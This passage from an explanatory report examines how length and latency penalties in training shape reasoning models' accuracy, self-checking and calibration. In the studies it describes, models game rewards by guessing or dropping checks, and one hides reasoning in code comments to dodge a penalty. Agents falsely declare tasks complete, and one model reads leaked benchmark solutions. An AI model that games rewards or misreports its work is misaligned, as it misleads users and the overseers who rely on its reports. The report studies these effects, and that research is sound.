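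OpenAI has also offered an "Answer now" button, which stops the thinking and produces an answer immediately. The Decoder argues that the button makes sense only as a way to improve engagement metrics, and that anyone who wants a good answer should ignore it. But it has an advantage over a shorter default, because it cuts the thinking only for people who ask for that, which gives the company less reason to hurry everyone else. The danger is that a record of who pressed it, and when, is a very direct measure of impatience, and a router trained to avoid those presses would learn to avoid slow models.

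### Making the wait easier

Companies can also make a long wait easier to bear without cutting thinking time. Part of Anthropic's original problem was that Claude Code looked frozen, and a better display might have fixed that without lowering quality. A programmer who can see that the agent is reading a third file has less reason to think it has crashed. In the hotel chatbot experiment, typing dots removed most of the harm from a 20-second wait.

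Since November 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to interrupt a long task and add information without starting again. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking began to show a plan before it finished, so that users could correct a misunderstanding after a few seconds instead of several minutes. In September 2026, OpenAI also tried distracting users from the wait by giving some of them a game of Snake to play while ChatGPT generated their images. OpenAI has not published whether such features make people more willing to wait for better answers.

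Other changes shorten the wait itself. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has answered some common factual questions with "Fast answers" when it has a high-confidence answer ready. Answering simple lookups quickly, such as a request for the Seven Wonders of the World, may reduce the pressure to shorten thinking on harder questions. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6 Pro faster and let it divide a task among several agents working at the same time. Parallel work can produce an answer sooner without reducing total thinking, though it may cost just as much.

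The biggest change came on 7 October 2026, when OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT that can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to the answer as it finds more. This separates the wait for the first word from the time spent thinking. If people mostly mind the wait before the answer starts, the model could think for as long as before while driving fewer of them away.

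It could also mislead people who leave early. The tenant might read after five seconds that her landlord can keep the deposit, and close the page before the model reaches the exception. Her wait would look short and her visit successful, even though she left with the wrong answer. To find out how often this happens, OpenAI would need to count how often later text contradicts the first part of an answer, and how many people are still there to read it.

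## Training penalties on length and effort

Cursor, Meta, DeepSeek and MiniMax have all said that they penalize their models during reinforcement learning for the tokens, steps or seconds they use. Unlike a lower default setting, these penalties change the model's weights. Because the penalties are deliberate, outsiders can sometimes read the formula and work out what it encourages.

### A fixed price per token

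Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe the simplest version:

reward = 1 − γ × tokens, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

Here γ is a small constant that the developer picks. At γ = 0.0001, a correct answer that took 1,500 tokens earns 0.85 and one that took 200 earns 0.98. Both earn far more than a wrong answer, but the penalty can affect more than the choice between correct answers. The model has to set how long it thinks before its answer can be graded, so ways of answering should be compared by their average reward. The table compares three ways of answering a multiple-choice question with four options.

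| γ | 1,500 tokens, 88% right | 200 tokens, 80% right | 20-token guess, 25% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Thorough reasoning earns the most reward only if the per-token penalty γ is below about 0.00007. At 0.0005, it earns less than a blind guess, so training would teach the model to guess on questions where 200 tokens of thought don't help and it can only reason at length or guess. Above 0.00067, a correct answer that took 1,500 tokens earns less than a wrong one.

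*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the effect of a high length penalty on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token in both cases. After 50 training steps, the model's average response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 percent.

Training raised the average reward even though the accuracy score fell. The original responses earned an average of 0.54 for accuracy and lost 0.39 for length, for a net reward of 0.15. The shortened ones earned 0.36 and lost 0.15, for a net of 0.21. A model that solves a word problem in 78 tokens has little repetition to cut, so it had to shorten its responses by leaving out reasoning steps.

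### How Cursor prices effort

A fixed price treats the tenth token and the ten-thousandth alike. Cursor uses a price that falls as the work gets longer. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the penalty on its coding agent is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1−q))

where x measures effort, and k and q set how quickly the price falls. Effort is a weighted sum of the tokens the agent uses for thinking, for calling tools and for its final message, the tokens that the tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1).

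| Effort so far (x) | Total penalty | Price of a little more effort, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

If one attempt at an easy task takes 3 units of effort and another takes 8, the longer attempt loses 2 more points. On a hard task, an attempt that takes 104 units loses only about 0.5 points more than one that takes 99.

Cursor says it uses the penalty because on easy tasks "every additional bit of effort is felt more acutely" than on tasks where the agent may make hundreds of tool calls. It presents the penalty as part of giving developers a good experience, which it says depends on the time and resources the model takes. Cursor is therefore openly training the model with users' waiting in mind. The penalty doesn't depend on anyone's ratings, because Cursor's engineers decided how waiting feels and wrote that into the reward.

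The agent learned to make several tool calls at once, which saves turns and time without losing information. But the formula also penalizes the text that tools return, so opening a long file increases the agent's penalty. If the tenant's lease were such a file, reading page nine would add to the penalty.

The penalty per unit falls, but the total penalty keeps rising, so giving up early on a hard task still avoids a large penalty. Stopping at 3 units instead of 99 reduces it by 16 points. If the developer multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before subtracting it, finishing the task would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 16 percentage points.

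Models also put text where it is penalized less. Cursor noticed Composer leaving long chains of thought in code comments, and sometimes adds rewards during training to correct such habits. A penalty on thinking tokens alone would encourage this, but Cursor doesn't attribute the habit to its length penalty, and its measure of effort also counts the tokens in tool calls.

### Is the penalty to blame, or the training?

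Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small open reasoning model, with a fixed penalty per token. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.9 to 77.2 percent as responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, accuracy fell from 31.1 to 27.5 percent, or about one of the 30 questions, as responses shrank from 8,301 tokens to 6,437.

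They blame two faults. The first is that a fixed penalty per token reduces rewards most on hard problems, which need the longest reasoning. The second is how the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sets its baseline. GRPO samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct, each takes 4,000 tokens, and the penalty γ is 0.0001 per token. Each correct response earns 0.6 and the group's average is 0.15, so a correct response scores 0.45 above average. Without the penalty, it would score 0.75 above average. The penalty shrinks this difference even though both correct responses are the same length, because it doesn't apply to wrong responses.

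The usual form of GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which would cancel that loss when the correct responses are equally long. But this step causes a different problem on easy questions. Suppose all eight responses are correct, four with 200 tokens and four with 220, earning rewards of 0.980 and 0.978. After the division, this tiny gap affects training as strongly as the gap between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. A smaller γ wouldn't help, because the spread would shrink with it. Cursor left this step out of Composer 2's training for essentially this reason. The same problem may also explain why Peng and colleagues' model lost the most accuracy on the easiest benchmark, where a fixed penalty should have done the least harm.

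Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, go further and argue that poor optimisation, not the penalty, causes the loss of accuracy. They work at the chip maker NVIDIA and used the bluntest penalty available, truncation, which gives no reward to any response longer than a limit. With a 4,000-token limit, they found three problems in ordinary training:

- Cutting responses off made the rewards noisier, which distorted the comparisons within each group.
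- The method ignored large updates to a small set of rare words, about 1 percent of tokens. Many were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which a model changes course.
- For nearly half of the questions at the start of training, all 16 responses earned nothing, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, about 40 percent of questions earned full marks every time. Neither kind teaches the model much.

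They fixed these problems by measuring the spread over the whole batch of questions, allowing larger updates to the rare words, and discarding questions on which every response scored the same. Their 7-billion-parameter model then recovered its original accuracy on the 2024 AIME with responses more than 70 percent shorter. Changing only how they measured the spread raised accuracy by about 3 percent at roughly the same length, so at least some of the usual loss of accuracy comes from the optimisation.

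That conclusion fits truncation better than it fits a per-token penalty. Under a 4,000-token limit, a correct answer gets the same reward at 3,900 tokens as at 400, so the model gains no reward by giving up accuracy for brevity. Under a penalty of 0.005 per token, Llama's reward went up as its accuracy went down, and a better optimiser would have followed that reward more closely. When Liu and colleagues combined their training recipe with other penalties, those penalties no longer improved the tradeoff between accuracy and length. They only changed where on it the model ended up, which a developer still has to choose.

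A declared penalty can also shorten output more than its designer intended. When Liu and colleagues trained their model without the step that discards uninformative questions, easy questions came to dominate the training, so the model's output settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

To find out whether a length penalty reduces accuracy, the penalized model should be compared with the same model trained without the penalty. Peng and colleagues also trained another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with no length penalty, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 65.0 to 68.1 percent. With the fixed length penalty, it averaged 64.6 percent, only 0.4 points below the original model but 3.5 points below the model trained without the penalty.

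### Charging less for hard questions

The most common refinement makes the penalty depend on a question's difficulty, which developers usually estimate from how often the model solves it during training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the solve rate raised to a power. If the power is 1, a question the model solves one time in ten carries a ninth of the penalty of one it solves nine times in ten. Peng and colleagues also scale their method's penalty by the solve rate, and they compare a correct response's length only with the lengths of other correct responses.

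*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses length as a sign of difficulty. In one setting, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 + 4 ÷ √tokens. Going from 300 tokens to 600 lowers the reward by 0.07, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. The models trained only on grade-school problems, but their reasoning also got shorter on competition problems.

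*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives a reason to concentrate on questions of medium difficulty. In experiments with Qwen3 models, reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Accuracy on those questions peaked near the average length of a correct response and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. Applying length rewards directly sometimes backfired, making responses longer or causing repetitive loops.

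All of these methods need a grader that can detect wrong answers. If the grader misses that an answer about a lease omits an exception, every shallow answer passes, the solve rate approaches 100 percent, and the question counts as easy. The penalty is then heaviest on questions where the model's omissions go undetected.

### Targets and steps

A developer can instead set a target length for the model. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, warns that a model rewarded for hitting a token count can fill the space with repetition. It recommends penalizing only excess length, and rewarding a shorter response only if the answer is still good. A short response may mean that the case was obvious, or that the model produced a popular answer without using the input.

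Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to charge only for the parts of the reasoning that didn't help. They divide a response into steps and measure how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Few steps matter much by this measure, with only 4 percent exceeding a gain of 0.5. The method then works as follows:

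1. The target length is the median length of the correct responses to the same question.
2. A response that exceeds the target gets a total penalty proportional to the excess.
3. The steps share this penalty, and those that helped least take the largest shares.

Suppose a correct response uses 6,000 tokens when the target is 4,000. With the penalty strength set to 1, the total penalty is 0.5. If the response has two steps, one with a gain of 1 and one with no gain, the useful step could lose 0.13 and the useless one 0.37.

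The table compares the variants on small open models. The six-benchmark averages cover mathematics, science and programming.

| Penalty | Tested by | Model size | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Peng and colleagues | 1.5B | GSM8K | 86.9 → 77.2 | 1,700 → 224 |
| Scaled to solve rate | Peng and colleagues | 1.5B | GSM8K | 86.9 → 86.9 | 1,700 → 672 |
| Scaled to solve rate | Peng and colleagues | 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 31.1 → 29.8 | 8,301 → 6,109 |
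| Lighter on long answers | Ling and colleagues | 7B | GSM8K | 92.6 → 90.1 | 1,629 → 218 |
| Lighter on long answers | Ling and colleagues | 7B | AIME 2024 | 54.7 → 55.7 | 12,816 → 9,056 |
| Truncation (ThinkPrune) | Li and colleagues | 1.5B | Average of six | 42.3 → 42.2 | 9,988 → 5,810 |
| Maximum length (L1-Max) | Li and colleagues | 7B | Average of six | 57.8 → 54.3 | 11,733 → 4,897 |
| Stepwise | Li and colleagues | 7B | Average of six | 57.8 → 59.5 | 11,733 → 5,872 |

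Good methods cut these models' reasoning by 30 to 60 percent with little or no loss of accuracy, so much of that reasoning was redundant. Accuracy falls when a method cuts much more, as on GSM8K, where two methods removed 87 percent of the tokens. Most of these comparisons come from the researchers who invented the methods, and a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 12,000 tokens per question may produce far more redundant reasoning than a current commercial model.

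Penalties also affect responses to kinds of questions they were never applied to. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes training a model to shorten its reasoning only on mathematics problems it had mastered. The model then wrote less on programming, instruction-following and general-knowledge questions too, and its accuracy held steady or improved. The shorter reasoning would presumably extend to lease questions as well, but those have no answer key like the ones for these tests, so a developer can't easily check accuracy.

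### One model with several prices

Effort settings and length penalties can be two ends of the same mechanism. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek taught one model to think for different lengths of time. During training, an instruction at the start of the prompt gives an effort level between 1 and 100. The penalty per reasoning token shrinks exponentially as that level rises:

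penalty = k × tokens ÷ reference length, up to a cap

k = k₀ × e^(−(effort − lowest effort) ÷ τ)

The constant k₀ sets the overall size of the penalty, and τ sets how fast it falls as effort rises. If τ were 25, the penalty per token would be about seven times as large at effort 50 as at effort 100, the levels behind the "low" and "max" options that DeepSeek sells to developers. Training compares each response only with others to the same question at the same effort, so a long response at high effort is never judged against a short one at low effort.

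Raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 66.0 to 74.2. The model used about 2.5 times as many tokens at 100 as at 25. An effort of 60 to 80 was enough for most of the gain and used less than half as many tokens as the maximum.

This design makes a penalty partly reversible, because a user who wants more thought can ask for the behaviour that DeepSeek trained with a lower penalty. It also makes the default effort setting more important, because a company can lower it to give users the behaviour that the heaviest penalties produced, without changing the model's weights.

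DeepSeek had used a length penalty before. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists one among the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. To explore what longer thinking could do, the company also trained an experimental version, Speciale, with a reduced penalty. Speciale trained only on reasoning data and had extra material on mathematical proofs, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

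### Paying for seconds

An agent's token count can be a poor measure of how long the user waits. Suppose an agent needs three web searches that take 10 seconds each. Running them one after another takes 30 seconds, and running them together takes 10. The agent writes about the same number of tokens either way, so a penalty on tokens can't teach it to prefer the faster plan.

The Chinese company MiniMax rewards speed directly. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the reward at each step is the sum of a performance score, a weighted score for good working habits and a weighted score for speed, which depends on how long the task takes to complete. The speed score is meant to encourage the agent to find work it can do in parallel. MiniMax's *Forge*, a description of its training system, says that without such an incentive "you get agents that are correct but slow in practice". When it announced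 its M2.5 model, MiniMax pointed to the deadlines and time constraints of real work.

DeepSeek, too, included a latency penalty when it trained V4.1-Flash to work in teams of agents, along with a bonus for delegating and communicating. The bonus and the penalty are compatible because a team can do more work in the same time.

A stronger form of penalty divides the reward by the time taken. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents that write and run machine-learning programs. A program that scores 0.8 after 10 minutes earns 0.08 per minute, so it beats one that scores 0.9 after 30 minutes, which earns 0.03. The method found good solutions in less time than ordinary reinforcement learning. Because a program that crashes immediately takes almost no time, the method treats every failure as having used the full time limit and also deducts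 10 points. Counting only elapsed time would penalize quick failures too lightly. Similarly, an assistant's careless answer takes little of the user's time until it turns out to be wrong.

A time reward can favour longer thinking. Ma and colleagues gave a bonus for using the available time. The bonus rises quickly and then levels off, so a correct answer at half the time limit earns 71 percent of the full bonus. They also multiplied the reported thinking time by different factors during training to imitate faster and slower machines. Without such variation, a model could learn habits that suit only the hardware it trained on. According to Zhu and Li's survey, most studies of concise reasoning don't report latency because it varies so much with hardware and software.

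Training systems can also favour short responses by accident. To keep their hardware busy, developers often start many responses at once and train on whichever finish first, so short responses dominate the early batches. DeepSeek sometimes discards the earliest short responses so that the model doesn't become too brief, and limits how many responses from each dataset it generates at once. MiniMax lets the trainer pick early finishers only from a window near the front of the queue, typically 30 percent of the queue's length. These biases are a hidden form of latency pressure that comes from delays inside the company's own data centre rather than from waiting users. Both companies found and countered them, but a developer who hadn't checked could end up with a model that answers too briefly and not know the cause.

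### What developers say the penalties are for

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), training for the model behind the company's consumer assistant "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then compressed its reasoning to far fewer tokens, and then lengthened it again to get better results. A snapshot from the middle of training would therefore give a misleading picture of how the penalty affects length.

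| Developer and model | What lowers the reward | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Tokens, tool calls and turns | Quick solutions to easy requests, room to think on hard ones |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Thinking time | Serving reasoning to billions of users |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash | Reasoning tokens, less at higher effort | Balancing serving cost against quality |
| MiniMax, M2 series | Time to complete a task | Agents that are efficient as well as correct |

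Only Cursor explains its penalty in terms of how extra effort feels to the user who is waiting. MiniMax wants fast agents because slow ones are less useful. DeepSeek mainly cites the cost of output tokens, and Meta mainly cites token efficiency at a huge scale, though both also mention response times.

Meta and DeepSeek both look for ways to add thinking without making users wait longer. In Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode, several agents reason in parallel. Liu and colleagues found that short responses help with this, because a model can write many of them at once. Within the same thinking time, their shortened 7-billion-parameter model was about 27 percent more accurate on the 2024 AIME than the original. In that case, the penalty increased the amount of reasoning per second without reducing the total.

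### Cutting repetition or cutting checks

A model that states the same result three times can drop two of those statements without harm. If it drops the step in which it would have caught its own mistake, the mistake may remain. Repetition and checking can look identical in the text because most checks confirm what the model already had, and so appear redundant.

Suppose that rereading a lease for exceptions takes 400 tokens and corrects the answer for one tenant in 50. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the check incurs a penalty of 0.04 but raises the average reward for correctness by only 0.02, so training would remove it. At 50 tokens a second, the check takes 8 seconds, and a tenant with a $1,500 deposit at stake would willingly wait that long for a one-in-50 chance of saving it. Removing the check increases the net reward, but the reward treats an error that loses a deposit the same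 as any other wrong answer.

Stepwise penalties don't fully solve this. A check that confirms a correct answer barely raises that answer's probability, so Li and colleagues' method gives the check one of the largest shares of the penalty. A check that corrects a mistake raises the probability a lot and keeps its reward. Whether the model keeps checking therefore depends on how often its training questions lead it to make mistakes that a check can catch. The method also requires a known correct answer to each training question, which is easy to provide in mathematics but hard for advice.

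Average accuracy is a weak test of whether a model has stopped checking its work. If a model's first solution is right on 99 percent of questions and checking fixes half of the rest, removing every check lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that is two or three questions, a difference that chance could easily hide. The loss would be obvious if a developer looked only at questions where the first solution was wrong, because the share the model corrected would fall from half to zero.

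Training may also change the first solutions, so a cleaner test would give the original and penalized models the same partial reasoning with a planted mistake and count how often each detects it. A developer could also ask both models to recheck their finished answers. If the penalized model corrects many more of its mistakes than the original, it still has the ability to check but has stopped using it. If both correct equally few, the reasoning that the penalized model lost was probably repetition.

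Outcome efficiency, which Zhu and Li describe, is the share of a response's tokens written by the time the model first reaches the correct answer. It improves whenever a model stops checking, whether or not the checks were useful. Process efficiency is a better measure because it falls when the checks repeat one another, not merely because there are several. Think-Bench, a set of 1,375 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, marks the steps a solution needs and also scores the quality of a model's reflection. A penalty that removed only repetition should leave those steps in place.

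For agents, the most direct test is to check whether a task is complete when they say it is. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. When an agent declares a task complete, the benchmark verifies the work and makes the agent continue if the work fails. Of these declarations, 92 percent came in runs that never passed. A failing agent can make several false claims in one run, which inflates the figure, and the benchmark wasn't designed to study length penalties. But a developer could run the same agent through it before and after training with a penalty. If the agent finished sooner and made more false claims, the penalty would have removed checks that the agent needed.

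## Whether faster answers are shallower or more overconfident

Agents check their work less at lower reasoning effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels. They counted the steps in which an agent planned a check, ran one, or compared a result with what it expected. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, Claude Sonnet 5 passed some tasks at both its highest and lowest effort, and on those it averaged 12.3 such steps at the highest and 6.6 at the lowest. On tasks it failed at both, it averaged 5.5 and 4.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, all eight models checked more at high effort.

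The missing checks made no difference to these results because the comparison excluded every task whose result changed with effort. If a check had turned a failure into a pass, the model would have passed that task only at high effort, and the task would have been excluded.

Raising effort often increased the number of tasks solved, but not always. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high effort to the next level, it solved five Terminal-Bench tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had passed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task ran only once per level, so chance may explain some of this change. Extra checks can also give false reassurance. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort level that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test showed that it didn't. The low-effort run passed the same task.

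Agents also look things up more at high effort. The SWE-Bench Pro files originally included a project history that could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at its highest effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77 to 59 percent. Looking up the answer is cheating on a benchmark, but it is what an assistant should do when a tenant asks about the deposit law in their state. An assistant that reasons less might therefore consult fewer sources. However, searching for a ready-made fix is a special case, and Sun and colleagues didn't count the sources that assistants consult when people ask for advice.

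Turning reasoning off can make an agent slower. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls on tasks it solved at every reasoning level, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Pressure for speed would therefore not necessarily eliminate an agent's reasoning.

### Answers that leave things out

A pass-or-fail test can't detect an answer that is correct but incomplete. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including essays, translations and short answers, most of which allow partial credit. GPT-5.6 Luna earned 79 percent of full marks at low effort and 93 percent at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 earned about the same at every effort level. Twenty-four questions are too few to show how common either pattern is.

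The same cut in effort did no harm when the models graded answers instead of writing them. Graders with the official answer gave almost identical marks at low and high effort. When Lin removed both the official answer and the marking criteria, marks rose by 7 percentage points and the graders agreed with each other much less. An answer looks better to a grader who has nothing to compare it with, and the tenant is in the same position when she rates advice about her lease.

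Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something, like car repairs, whose buyers can't tell how much they needed even after using it. They suggest starting each task at the lowest effort and raising it only if the result fails a check. In their experiments, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. This approach works for code that comes with tests, but the tenant has no test that would expose a problem with the quick answer.

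### Raters like long answers

People tend to prefer long answers, as the votes on compar:IA showed, so impatience could shorten an assistant's reasoning without shortening the visible answer.

Experts also tend to prefer longer answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues asked practising lawyers to compare answers to realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions designed to produce three levels of quality. In 300 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the better answer 70.3 percent of the time. The researchers then had the model rewrite the worse answers to be longer than the better ones. When the same lawyers compared the new pairs, they preferred the better answer only 43.7 percent of the time.

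If length helps an answer as much as it hurts its rival, these figures imply that the lawyers would choose the better of two equally long answers about 57 percent of the time. Length would then account for roughly two-thirds of the better answer's original advantage over chance. Some of this effect may not be bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. But if length can sway lawyers this much, a tenant is unlikely to notice that a long, well-organized answer left out page nine.

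This preference gets into training data. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that raters choose longer responses disproportionately often, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Developers can correct for this, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested some reward models that had been trained to have no length bias. But the correction can go too far. Two methods that Lamparth and colleagues describe made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

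Grading against a rubric, or list of criteria, solves only part of the problem. Lin found no sign that graders with a rubric preferred longer answers for their length, but a model trained on a rubric can still learn to write more. In one case that Lamparth and colleagues describe, criteria about whether a response included something carried 90 percent of the weight, and longer responses met more of them. An assistant could earn a point for mentioning exceptions by telling a tenant to "check your lease for exceptions", without having checked the lease.

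### Long answers with little reasoning behind them

Users' impatience and their preference for longer answers could together produce long answers that rest on little reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, 500 tokens take 10 seconds to generate, whether they go into the model's reasoning or its answer. If the model uses them to reread a tenant's lease before answering, she waits another 10 seconds for the first word and sees nothing from the extra work. She can read extra paragraphs as they appear, and they make the answer look more thorough. Feedback from users like her would reward a model for moving tokens from its reasoning to its answer.

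None of these studies observed this. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much reasoning lay behind the long answers that lawyers preferred, and Lin didn't train any models. Two examples hint that a model's work can move from one place to another. GPT-5.6 Luna took more steps when it couldn't reason first, and Cursor's Composer left long chains of thought in code comments. The work isn't always lost when it moves, since a model that goes through the lease clause by clause in its visible answer is still checking it.

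A company could look for the problem by tracking reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately across versions. If answers grew while reasoning shrank, it could have graders review the answers to a sample of questions with known exceptions and count how many exceptions were missed.

### What calibration measures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90 percent confidence and 50 with 60 percent confidence. It gets 40 of the first group right, or 80 percent, and 30 of the second, or 60 percent. It is overconfident by 10 points on the first group, and its confidence matches its accuracy on the second, so the average gap is 5 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

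A low calibration error doesn't by itself make stated confidence useful. If the same model said it was 70 percent sure every time, its error would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

A model that answers too quickly can still be well calibrated if its confidence drops to match its accuracy, so only experiments can show whether this happens in assistants.

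### What happens when a model stops doubting itself

Some kinds of reasoning clearly improve calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models with about 32 billion parameters answer questions and then rate their confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Reasoning models were better calibrated than related non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the six reasoning models have identical published scores, probably by mistake, so the true count may differ. One non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5, put its confidence at about 85 or 95 percent on more than four-fifths of a set of trivia questions, but got only 72 percent of them right.

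The models in these comparisons differ in more than how they reason, but Yoon and colleagues also varied the reasoning directly. They gave ordinary models three examples of slow thinking to imitate, in which a model considered alternatives and revised its conclusions. On the trivia questions, this cut one model's calibration error from 15.0 points to 2.9, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3 to 80.0 percent.

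In another experiment, GPT-4.1 removed parts of the reasoning a model had already written, and the original model answered again using what was left. The table shows results on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA.

| Reasoning the model saw | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 49.1% | 19.5 points |
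| No hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 points | 50.0% | 26.2 points |
| No detours or second thoughts | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| None | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 45.7% | 35.9 points |

The model was as accurate without its detours and second thoughts as with them, but it was far worse calibrated. A company that tested only accuracy would have concluded that those steps were useless. Li and colleagues' stepwise length penalty is heaviest on steps that don't make the correct answer more likely, so it might remove this kind of reasoning.

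The experiment didn't test a model trained to be brief. Someone else had edited the reasoning to remove expressions of doubt, which may itself have made the model more confident. A model trained under a length penalty might learn to express the same uncertainty in fewer words.

Yoon and colleagues also cut reasoning short at different points, and found that most measures of calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models got further through it. Making the models continue after they would normally have stopped didn't reliably improve calibration any further. A company may therefore make its assistant more overconfident if it cuts off useful reasoning, but may not if it removes only what comes after that.

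### When more thinking doesn't help

Studies that vary a model's reasoning effort disagree about whether more effort improves calibration. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities by giving a range likely to contain the true number. A well-calibrated model's 90 percent ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten. More reasoning effort generally improved calibration, though GPT-5.1 gained very little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant change in calibration with effort across several models combined. At higher effort, the models gave wider ranges, but these didn't contain the truth significantly more often.

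*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse at guessing how confident experts were in statements about climate science when it was given more room to think. With no thinking, it overestimated their confidence by 6 percentage points, and with a budget of 384 tokens it overestimated it by 21.3. On a second set of statements, the overestimate rose from 15.6 points to 35.6. These results run against the worry that faster answers are more overconfident, but guessing what experts believe is an unusual task, and a model that gets it wrong isn't necessarily overconfident about its own answers.

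*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of effort. Calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. More reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers, as the drift-diffusion model predicts when the evidence is misleading. But this comparison excludes every question that more reasoning helped a model get right, so it can't show whether more reasoning makes calibration worse overall.

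A likely reason is that a language model reads its own earlier text as it writes. If it starts with a wrong guess, each sentence supporting that guess makes the next one more likely, and the accumulated support looks like evidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this "hypothesis lock-in". Their data don't settle whether it causes overconfidence. They tested a small Llama model on 47 trick questions, and its calibration error fell from 10.4 points with a light thinking budget to 1.5 with a heavy one. But they also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. These results can't both describe the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

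Comparing long and short responses from the same model doesn't resolve the disagreement either. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Hard questions probably cause all three. But if a model's confidence drops partly because of difficulty during reasoning, cutting the reasoning short might leave the model overconfident on hard questions.

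*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models at four levels of difficulty and found that they became more overconfident as the questions got harder. It also found that reasoning models' stated confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than other models' was. A router that avoided slow models could therefore cause the most harm on hard questions, but none of the studies cited here tested a router.

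The experiments suggest that some reasoning, especially reconsidering an answer, helps a model's confidence match its accuracy, but not that each additional second helps. Reducing a model's reasoning time from three minutes to one might leave its calibration unchanged or even improve it, while stopping it from reconsidering its answers could make it much more overconfident at the same accuracy.

### Admitting there is no answer

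Sometimes an assistant should say that it can't answer. If a tenant asks how soon her landlord must return the deposit and the lease doesn't say, the assistant should tell her so instead of inventing a deadline.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing models before and after various methods of shortening their reasoning. The test questions came with text that didn't contain the answer.

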